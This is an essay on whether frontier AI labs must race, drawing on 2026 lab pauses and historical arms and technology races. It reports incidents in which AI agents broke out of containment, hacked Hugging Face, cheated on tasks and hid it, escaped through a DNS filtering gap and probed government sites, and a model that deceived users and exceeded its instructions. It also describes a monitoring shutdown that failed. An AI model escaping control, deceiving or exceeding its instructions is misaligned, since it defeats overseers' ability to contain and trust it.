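Nobody has measured *d*. The essay *America First* argues that slower American labs would probably slow open models elsewhere, but acknowledges that this is speculative. A rough value can be derived from estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If the gap between them nevertheless stays the same, the Chinese lab's own research accounts for only about 53% of its progress (1 divided by 1.9) and the rest must come from elsewhere, which would put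 *d* near one half. A leader's slowdown would take time to affect a follower, because the follower could keep learning from the leader's existing models for months.

Export controls, security and limits on distillation all affect how much of its lead the leader would keep if it slowed down. The next table shows the lead left after the leader spends a year at half speed. It assumes that, without new measures, half of the follower's progress comes from its own research and half from the leader.

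| Measures taken during the year | Lead left from 7 months | Lead left from 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| Export controls cut the follower's own research by a fifth | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| Security and limits on distillation halve what it copies | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Both | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| Security and limits on distillation end all copying | 7 | 3 |

In the last row the lead doesn't shrink, because the leader at half speed goes exactly as fast as a follower that relies on its own work. But without copying, a leader at full speed would have stretched its seven-month lead to 13 months, so slowing down leaves it with six months less lead, compared with three if copying continues. Better security gives the leader more room to slow down, but also increases the lead it gives up for each month of slowing.

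Without good security, a lead of any length may be worth little. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and erase most of that lead overnight. He writes that labs are not on course to withstand theft by a determined state, and that a slower pace would give them time to improve their security. The Reuters findings suggest that chip controls encourage copying through distillation, so controlling chips without also limiting copying may preserve less of the lead than the table implies.

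Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them is the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which belongs to SpaceX.

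Parrack considers computing power the real American advantage and estimates it at nine to one. The United States would keep its chips under a limit on research and could use them to run AI across its economy and armed forces. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, America would have about 17 times as much left for other uses as China. Parrack also doubts that working at full speed always brings the fastest progress, since OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. His case is weaker if China pools its chips while American labs keep theirs apart, or if export controls fail. Ordinary safety rules would use up far less of the advantage than a year at half speed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost of such rules at perhaps 1–2%.

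A single American lab has much less room to slow down. Its rivals have plenty of chips and depend little on any one competitor. A lead of 5 points on Epoch's index amounts to about two and a half months. If *d* were only 0.1, a lab with that lead would lose it after less than six months at half speed. It would then become a follower and could learn from the labs that had passed it.

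## How labs have behaved under pressure, and when they held back

A lab that could lose its position within months has a reason to put speed first in everyday decisions. Under growth-first norms, staff do this by default, without anyone having to argue for it each time. Journalists and former employees have described such norms at several labs since 2023. In 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, cancelled a release and kept finished models from the public. Those delays are the most direct test so far of whether a lab can slow down without losing its position.

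### What labs count, and when they launch

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" inside OpenAI. The New York Times reported that he told employees the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, and that a newer, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. One goal was to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Most consumer companies have a target like this, but it rewards whatever brings people back. OpenAI had already had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that April because it flattered users.

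Rivals' schedules also influence when labs release models. OpenAI presented GPT-4o in May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that the safety team squeezed its tests into a single week to meet the date, and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful for staff but denied cutting corners on safety. In December 2025, after Google released its strong Gemini 3 model, Sam Altman declared a "code red" and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within days. According to The Wall Street Journal, some employees had asked for more time to improve the model, but executives went ahead with the release. Altman also postponed work on advertising to focus on ChatGPT, putting users and capability ahead of immediate revenue.

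Safety researchers compete with product teams for computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team studying how to control AI more capable than humans. In 2024, people familiar with the team's requests for computing power told reporters that managers had repeatedly turned the team down. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

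By August 2026 OpenAI had begun to monitor its most capable models whenever they trained or took tests with tools. It estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run what it monitored. That figure applies only to the monitored work, whereas the earlier percentage was a share of the company's computing power. The monitoring is probably harder to avoid, because a manager can put off a research team's request for chips indefinitely, but a training run that requires monitoring cannot start without it.

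Executives can also cite pressure from their investors. In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees warned in a court filing that the company would have more reason to cut corners on safety if it completed a planned restructuring that would give investors ordinary shares. Yet the law leaves the two leading labs a good deal of freedom. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors have to balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general obtained for the restructuring, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission when deciding questions of safety and security.

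Neither board therefore has a legal duty to hurry. Investors apply pressure mainly by deciding whether to invest more, and a lab that needs tens of billions of dollars for its next data centres has to keep persuading them to.

### Testing time and safety reports

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model. People familiar with the change blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

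That reply may be right for dangers that testers already know how to look for, but it is less convincing for new ones. One person who tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months, which is much longer than o3's testers had.

Labs usually publish a system card or model card with a new model, which describes the tests they ran and the risks they found. In 2025 several of these reports came late or not at all:

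- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published its model card about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental, but 60 British politicians later accused it of breaking an international commitment to be open about safety testing.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

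A late report matters most when a model is dangerous, because outsiders cannot check the lab's judgement until people are already using the model. But a late report is weak evidence of competitive pressure, because a company without rivals might also neglect paperwork, and the labs gave different excuses.

Lawmakers have since shown that this norm can change without slowing any lab relative to its rivals. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. In May, OpenAI published a separate document, described in OpenAI (2026), explaining how its practices match that law and the European Union's code of practice. Because the requirement applies to every large developer that serves California, a lab that finishes its report on time no longer gives a less careful rival a head start.

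### Safety policies that look to rivals

OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, dates from 2023, and its second version from April 2025. It sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the lower one, High, to customers until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches the higher one, Critical, needs safeguards even during development. An internal group recommends the safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee, can reject its advice.

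In the 2025 version, OpenAI also says it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, responded to the framework by warning that the race to the bottom was speeding up.

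His warning is only partly fair to this clause. Suppose two labs adopt it, and one relaxes its safeguards to just above the other's level. The second lab cannot respond by relaxing its own, because they are already weaker. The condition therefore prevents an endless downward spiral, but it still lets one careless developer's safeguards determine how far all the others can lower theirs. The lab that wants to relax also decides for itself whether the conditions are met.

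Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed more. In the first version, from September 2023, the company promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. A revision in October 2024 allowed it to lower its own safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and urged the American government to regulate. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Time magazine reported that Anthropic now promised to delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

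Anthropic's reason was that if a careful developer stopped while others went on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. This is almost word for word the second premise of the necessity claim. Google DeepMind had written in 2025 that its adoption of some safety measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Conditional promises have some support in Fernández Domingos and Han's simulations, where players who always held back never prevailed, while some who copied their rivals did. But a promise that applies only to the leader fails when nobody is clearly in front. When Anthropic and OpenAI were tied on Epoch AI's index, for example, each could have concluded under such a rule that the other had to slow down.

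Written policies were poor predictors of what labs did next. Nine months after Anthropic removed its promise to stop unilaterally, it delayed its next training run, although it had not promised to do so. At OpenAI, by contrast, the first slowdown of 2026 partly carried out an existing company rule.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents, models that act on their own over many steps, had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. According to Martin, the agents broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their tasks, and hid what they were doing. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume.

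OpenAI had a second reason for caution on August 7, when it concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. On August 18 the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model receives rewards for successful behaviour. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, with no stated end date. Heath adds in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company moved resources towards safety.

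Much of OpenAI's work continued. The company kept doing smaller training runs to check how the models behaved, gave safety research priority in its more secure computing environments, and allowed Astra work that already met the new standards. It wrote that the security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for either. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that customers would not pay for the additional monitoring.

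The same article reports that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. OpenAI's restraint during those two weeks was therefore close to unilateral, since its strongest competitor had publicly declined to join it. OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra the following month, and on October 23 that model was tied for first place on Epoch's index.

Outside pressure and a rule of OpenAI's own made the August pause less of a free choice. TechSpot, a technology news site, pointed out that the announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that failed to slow down. OpenAI's framework also required safeguards during the development of Critical models, though OpenAI had written that rule itself.

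The second pause followed another escape. On September 20 an experimental model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. The model used the gap to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the pause covered training, evaluations and tool use by OpenAI's most capable models. Work resumed on October 1 after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*.

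The escape tested the safeguards from August, which only partly worked. OpenAI aimed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting anything suspicious, and to stop the activity within another 30 if staff could not rule out a real problem. The alarm came within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. The two-week pause had given OpenAI enough time to install better monitoring, but not to make sure it could act on the alarms.

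OpenAI announced the September pause on Friday the 25th, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on American government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to need further pauses. OpenAI also abandoned training of the model that had escaped and planned to start again with better alignment. This was a larger sacrifice than the 11 days alone, because it wasted the computing power already used in the run.

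The pause did not stop OpenAI from selling new products. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote on September 29 that the company had been releasing models at "breakneck speed". It had launched two, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the previous week, the same week as the pause.

### A cancelled model and a postponed share offering

OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained why. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Gangwar reports that OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human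 help.

This is better evidence of restraint than either pause, because OpenAI found the fault in its own tests, before the model had reached the public, and gave up a product it had planned to sell. But a company without any special concern for safety might have made the same decision. Customers would not have wanted an agent that deceives people and exceeds its instructions, and after the summer's incidents, another incident could have been very expensive.

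The commercial gap was also short. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra and released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Rankings give a rough idea of how far holding back set OpenAI behind. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was 5 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's index, or about two and a half months. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days altogether. If each day had set OpenAI back a full day, the pauses would account for about 1.6 of the 5 points. The cancelled release and the large training run that stayed on hold may account for some of the rest, but Anthropic might have taken the lead anyway.

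In Gan's model of the race, with the baseline values and three evenly matched labs, the same 25-day delay lowers a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize only from about 33% to 32%. The real effect could be greater if an important customer or researcher left during the delay, but neither OpenAI's statements nor the press reports of its pauses describe such a loss. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, does report that the company said its pause hurt it competitively and argued that a lab holding back alone can fall behind. OpenAI was asking for common rules at the time, which gave it a reason to emphasize that harm.

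Altman also announced on the weekend of September 12 that OpenAI would delay its public share offering because of safety concerns. The offering could have raised tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, and Anthropic got access to that source of money first when it listed its shares in November. OpenAI's loss is hard to estimate, because investors might have paid less for its shares during a series of security incidents, and a company without public shareholders can more easily accept further delays.

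### Models that Anthropic kept back

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, dates the industry's caution to Anthropic's Mythos models, which were exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software and so useful to both defenders and attackers. Instead of releasing a Mythos model to everyone in April 2026, Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so they could repair their own systems first.

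Anthropic acted before any public disaster involving the model, which makes this a stronger example of restraint than the pauses that followed the Hugging Face attack. But the restraint was limited. A lab that withholds a model from customers gives up some revenue, but it can still use the model to write code and run experiments. If the model speeds up the lab's own research, the lab may extend its lead while appearing to hold back. Withholding the model also leaves competitors with less to distil.

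Delaying a model's use inside the lab is therefore the greater sacrifice, and Anthropic had done so by the end of November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, says the company had put off the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next training run by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay.

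Anthropic was in a comfortable position to do this. Claude Fable 5.2 had come out only weeks earlier and led Epoch's index, and customers could keep buying it. A lab in third place with an older model would have found the same decision harder.

### How investors reacted

AI shares fell in the days after the heads of the leading labs called for a slower pace in September, but the fall is weak evidence of what a lab loses by slowing down. Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet listed their shares, so investors were selling shares in other companies, such as the labs' suppliers. They may have feared that an industry-wide slowdown would reduce demand for chips and data centres. A rule that slowed every lab would cause that loss too, and perhaps a larger one. The claim that racing is necessary concerns what happens to a lab that slows down while its rivals continue.

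Anthropic's own share price is a more direct test, though a small one. The company sold shares at $83 each in November, in what The Straits Times calls a record-breaking debut, and they fell below that price in the week before Amodei's announcement. In early trading on November 30, after he had described the delayed training run and the waiting period, they were up about 8% at $98.85.

One morning's trading is not enough to show that investors liked the delay. The share price had been unsteady since the debut, other news may have moved it, and the measures were mild. The waiting period was also much shorter than the one Amodei had recommended, which is a sign of investor pressure on labs, according to the report. The rise is still evidence against the simplest version of the investor argument, that any announced delay makes shareholders sell. Some shareholders may have decided that a serious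 accident threatened their money more than losing a few weeks.

Altman's decision and Anthropic's also suggest different answers to whether public shareholders make it harder for a lab to hold back. OpenAI postponed its offering and went on pausing and cancelling as a private company. Anthropic delayed its training run within weeks of going public, and its shareholders did not prevent it. If shareholders do resist, they are more likely to do so once a delay starts to reduce revenue, which would take longer than the few weeks Anthropic had been listed.

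### What short delays can prove

Both companies remained at or near the top of the rankings after holding back. This shows that a frontier lab can stop for a few weeks. It also weakens the second premise, that slowing down means losing the advantage, at least for delays of this length.

Whether longer delays would also be harmless depends on why these were. OpenAI's two pauses took up 25 days, and customers could use its existing models throughout. A company with a yearly contract is unlikely to leave because a new model is two weeks late, but it might leave if the model were six months late and a competitor's was clearly better. The harm from delay may therefore grow slowly at first and then steeply, though nobody has yet observed the steep increase. A lab that paused for six months would also face competition from downloadable models that cost much less.

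The companies that held back, OpenAI and Anthropic, were also unusually strong, with the leading models, large revenues and investors who had committed enormous sums. Smaller labs might lose their funding after a similar pause, or might never risk one. A study of delays at only these two companies would miss both outcomes.

Rivals' behavior matters too. In August Anthropic saw no need to slow down, so OpenAI's first pause cannot have depended on a truce. By late September Amodei had called for a slower pace, and Martin notes that leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI all agreed with him within 24 hours. Their agreement was not binding and required nothing of them at that point, but it may have made OpenAI's second pause and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra seem less risky.

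Incidents and the threat of regulation prompted some of the delays but not all of them. OpenAI stopped training in July and September because its models had broken out. TechSpot reports that the Hugging Face attack had led to a Senate investigation by then, and Siegler mentions that the White House was planning to examine frontier models before their release. Anthropic's handling of Mythos and its November delay did not follow an accident with the models concerned. GPT-6.1 Astra falls in between, since OpenAI found the problem in its own tests but made the decision days after a very public failure.

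This pattern suggests that labs slow down most readily when haste has begun to harm them. An incident makes some of the danger to other people harmful to the lab too, through investigations, lost trust and possibly new laws. It is encouraging that outside pressure works. But relying on incidents to create that pressure is a poor way to prevent a catastrophe that gives no warning, and it would not have slowed a lab whose agents had been luckier or better at hiding what they did.

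The evidence from 2026 casts doubt on the third premise, that rivals will not slow down, but does not refute it. President Trump rejected any government effort to slow development. "We're leading China by a lot," he told reporters in September, in remarks that Condon quotes, and he wanted to keep that lead. The examples of restraint come from two American companies and don't show how a Chinese lab would respond to a long American pause.

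### Whether restraint serves the labs

Critics suspected other motives as soon as the labs began to talk about slowing down. An article from The Conversation, republished as EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, lists several ways in which the leading companies might benefit:

- A voluntary slowdown could put off stricter legislation, such as Sanders' proposal to ban superintelligence.
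- Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could prevent smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones, from catching up.
- The labs could recover some of the money they had spent on existing models.
- A pause for safety could be a convenient explanation if progress was levelling off anyway.

Siegler adds that the companies might want to control their spending before selling shares, or might have run out of computing power. TechSpot reports that the calls for a slowdown also helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit over suspected collusion.

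The charge about smaller competitors is the most substantial. A large lab can pay for extra monitoring and outside audits more easily than a new one, and export limits would slow Chinese labs whatever the motive behind them. These effects are a reason to look closely at how a rule is designed, but they don't prove that the labs' fears are insincere, since a badly designed rule would have the same effects even if its supporters were sincere.

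The explanation that progress had stalled fits the evidence worst. Anthropic's models reached new high scores in the autumn, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that the models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. Outsiders have a harder time ruling out a shortage of computing power, and a company short of chips would save them by pausing a large training run. But a shortage would not explain why OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra after training it, when it had already incurred most of the expense.

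OpenAI's stated policy on legislation goes further than it would need to if the company only wanted to avoid regulation. In September it promised to advocate international methods for deciding when development should slow or stop, even if this made its models less capable. But a company gives up little by supporting rules in general, and if it helps write them, it can make them easier to live with. Labs will show how committed they are by whether they support a specific law that works against their interests.

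Siegler's alternative explanation is that the labs "really just don't like what they're seeing on the frontier". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly wrote in September that the idea of "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously (quoted in Willison, 2026). His words are weaker evidence than a cancelled product, but they are consistent with Siegler's explanation. Employees at both companies had also risked their careers to argue for a slower pace, and they stood to gain much less than their employers from keeping out competitors.

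A call for regulation can also be both sincere and self-interested, as Bueno de Mesquita's point about firms that ask for regulation implies. An executive who asks for a limit on every lab may be honest about the risk and still hope to profit from the limit.

The cynical explanation also counts against the view that labs have to race. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down because it was good for business, competition was not forcing them to go as fast as they could.

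## What earlier technologies show about racing and restraint

The evidence from OpenAI's and Anthropic's conduct in 2026 covers only two companies over a few months, and outsiders know little about what their Chinese rivals were planning at the time. Historians of older technologies can often read both sides' records and compare what competitors believed about each other with what was true. They can also find out whether any competitor slowed down, what it gave up by doing so, and who enforced the slowdown.

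### Battleships

Germany passed five laws between 1898 and 1912 to enlarge its navy. Prasad and Welch write that it did so to displace Britain as Europe's leading power. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was faster and carried more heavy guns than any other battleship. The ship made older battleships obsolete, and Britain had many more of those than Germany, so by speeding up Britain gave away part of its lead. Germany then began to build dreadnoughts too.

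Germany was a real naval rival to Britain, and in 1909 British ministers feared that it was secretly building warships faster than it had announced. Churchill later joked that the Admiralty had demanded six ships and the economists had offered four, and that "we finally compromised on eight". Germany turned out to be building more slowly than the ministers had feared.

Neither Britain nor Germany would agree to slow down. When a British official asked Kaiser Wilhelm II to build fewer warships, he said he would rather fight because national honour was at stake. Talks in 1912 failed, largely because Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war. Germany then gave priority to its army for its own reasons, and Britain kept its naval lead.

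The claim that racing was necessary fits Britain much better than Germany. Britain imported much of its food and had a small army, so losing control of the sea could have meant losing a war. Germany was a land power and could have stayed safe with a smaller fleet. Both countries raced to build expensive battleships, but Germany's fought the main British fleet only once, at Jutland in 1916, and its submarines did far more harm to British supplies.

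In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their battleships, which are hard to hide. The limits lasted until Japan withdrew in the 1930s.

### The atomic bomb after the German threat faded

Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the early American project. The historian Alex Wellerstein dates the peak of that fear to mid-1942 in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015). In June the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. Compton had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German scientists saw the same possibilities. They did, but they judged a bomb harder to build than the Americans did. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), Hitler decided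 against a crash programme that same month because his advisers expected it to take three or four years.

American leaders were slow to give up their belief that they were racing Germany to build an atomic bomb. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German work was making no serious progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while any real possibility remained. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November an Allied mission found documents in Strasbourg that convinced its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, that Germany was not close to a bomb. The US Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes him pointing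 out that this was eight months before the first American test.

The work continued, and its purpose changed from deterring Germany to attacking Japan, which had no bomb. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon, once the German threat had gone. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published four decades later, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He writes that colleagues stayed most often because they wanted to know whether their calculations were right, while others hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan or worried about their careers. Wellerstein cautions in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (2012) that Rotblat's departure was more complicated than the usual story of a man following his conscience.

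None of these reasons depended on a German rival. Competition started the project, but by 1944 the project had staff, factories and a second use, and could continue without a competitor. Frontier labs also have customers, investors and curious researchers, so they might not slow down even if Chinese competition vanished.

The Bulletin's article accepts that the scientists were right to press ahead in 1942, given what they knew. It puts the project's cost at 0.4% of American national income in 1944, and argues that the project also sped up the Soviet bomb, because Soviet spies stole its secrets. The American government, which had long overestimated an earlier rival, underestimated the Soviet Union. The Soviets tested a bomb in 1949, almost four years earlier than American security experts had expected, according to Houghton's dissertation on atomic intelligence.

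### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many American experts became convinced that the Soviets would soon have enough missiles to destroy the American bomber force on the ground. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) give the intelligence services' forecast from a year earlier for mid-1961. The later figures come from a joint estimate of September 1961, reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), and from the historian Dwayne Day's *Of myths and missiles*.

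| Estimate of Soviet ICBMs ready to fire in 1961 | Number |
|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Actual number, according to Day | 4 |

The United States had about 40 intercontinental missiles. According to the September estimate, Soviet leaders had probably decided around 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design. Meanwhile, Soviet propaganda gave the impression of great strength. The Soviet Union was a hostile rival, but it was not rushing to deploy missiles as Americans thought.

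The highest forecast came from the Air Force, which stood to operate most of the new American missiles, and the lowest from the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money. Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defense in January 1961, believed that the Air Force had made an honest mistake. In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he recalls finding within about a month that the United States was ahead, with roughly 6,000 nuclear warheads to the Soviet Union's 300. Politicians also had reasons to believe in the gap. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* notes that the alarm helped Democrats in the 1960 election, and the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* records that John F. Kennedy later admitted on tape that he had helped spread the myth.

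Better information did not stop the build-up. President Eisenhower had thought that 20 to 40 long-range missiles would be enough. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers on land and 656 Polaris launchers in submarines. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* put the cost of keeping and improving the Minuteman force alone at $3.6 billion over the next five budget years. McNamara argued in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967) that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case".

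That principle makes sense for a country whose actions won't change what its rival does. But McNamara also recognised that each side's build-up triggered the other's (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2014). When both sides prepare for the worst, each makes the other's worst case more likely. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. They froze the number of launchers in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count them.

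The third premise of the necessity claim is that rivals will not slow down. The missile gap is a warning that officials can sincerely believe this for years when it is false, and that they can make it true by acting on it.

### Genetic engineering

In July 1974 a group of leading American biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and ruled out the most dangerous ones.

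Laboratories in several countries were competing to publish first, but they appear to have respected the pause. At first the only enforcement was the opinion of other scientists. From 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. Some researchers lost months and others several years before the agency relaxed the rules as the dangers came to seem smaller. An industry still developed. Genentech, founded in 1976, engineered bacteria to make human insulin, which American regulators approved in 1982.

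Asilomar is strong evidence that rival researchers can slow down together without a treaty. However, the scientists knew one another, depended on a few public funders and had almost nothing to sell. They also left biological weapons off the agenda, and a norm among scientists could not restrain a state that wanted such weapons. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning them in 1972, but the treaty included no inspections to reassure the Soviets that the Americans were complying. They suspected that the Americans would cheat and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, even though the United States had ended its own programme in 1969.

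### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

In 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Nobody has since produced good evidence of a cloned human being. Many countries ban attempts to clone people, and many also forbid heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's genes that its descendants would inherit.

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited with CRISPR. Other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and no other country rushed to catch up.

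Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, considers this restraint especially telling because countries kept to it without explicit coordination, even though such techniques could make them more competitive. Some countries have coordinated, however. A 1997 European convention bans heritable changes to the genome, and a protocol to it bans cloning people, though neither the United States nor China has joined. The competitive advantage is also doubtful. A country that edited embryos today would wait about 20 years for the children to grow up, and scientists still know too little about the genetics of intelligence or health to promise much. Meanwhile, parents, doctors and officials would bear the blame for any child who was harmed.

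The case therefore provides little evidence about whether governments would give up a large and immediate advantage. It does show that a rule can remain in force after someone breaks it. But He Jiankui's experiment harmed at most a few children, and the authorities could punish him afterwards. If a single AI system could cause a worldwide catastrophe, punishing its developer afterwards would not be enough.

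### Medicines

Drug companies compete hard, but none may sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Congress began to require evidence of safety in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. It added proof of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States. A company must satisfy the agency before it first tests a drug on people, and the trials then usually take years.

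The rule also applies to foreign companies that want American customers, so a careful company does not lose those customers to a careless one. Companies compete instead to find promising drugs sooner and run good trials faster. In December 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech received emergency authorisation for a covid vaccine, less than a year after scientists identified the virus. Moderna followed a week later.

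Russia approved a Covid-19 vaccine in August 2020, before large trials had shown that it worked. Nine Western companies responded in September by publicly promising not to seek approval without such trials. They had good commercial reasons, since regulators in their main markets would have rejected an untested vaccine and the public might have refused it. Still, the companies did not follow Russia's example, despite national rivalry and enormous demand.

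Mandatory testing costs money, and the delays it causes also lead to deaths. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of people, but nobody ran one until several vaccines were already in use. The people who approve research are blamed when it goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well, so they have more reason to refuse than to approve. The paper also reports that the FDA prohibited human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

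Drug regulation is the best precedent for a common rule, because companies with large investments have followed it for decades and still make money. But a drug is dangerous mainly to the people who take it, so stopping its sale prevents most of the harm. OpenAI's agents broke out during tests, before any customer could use the models involved. The permission a company needs before it first gives a drug to a person is a closer parallel for dangers that arise before release.

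### Valuable technologies that people left unused

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three investigated cases in which people gave up large benefits: challenge trials, geoengineering, and nuclear power. Geoengineering might cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, but scientists and campaigners have prevented even small experiments. Italy banned nuclear power altogether, and AI Impacts estimates that American safety rules made nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build.

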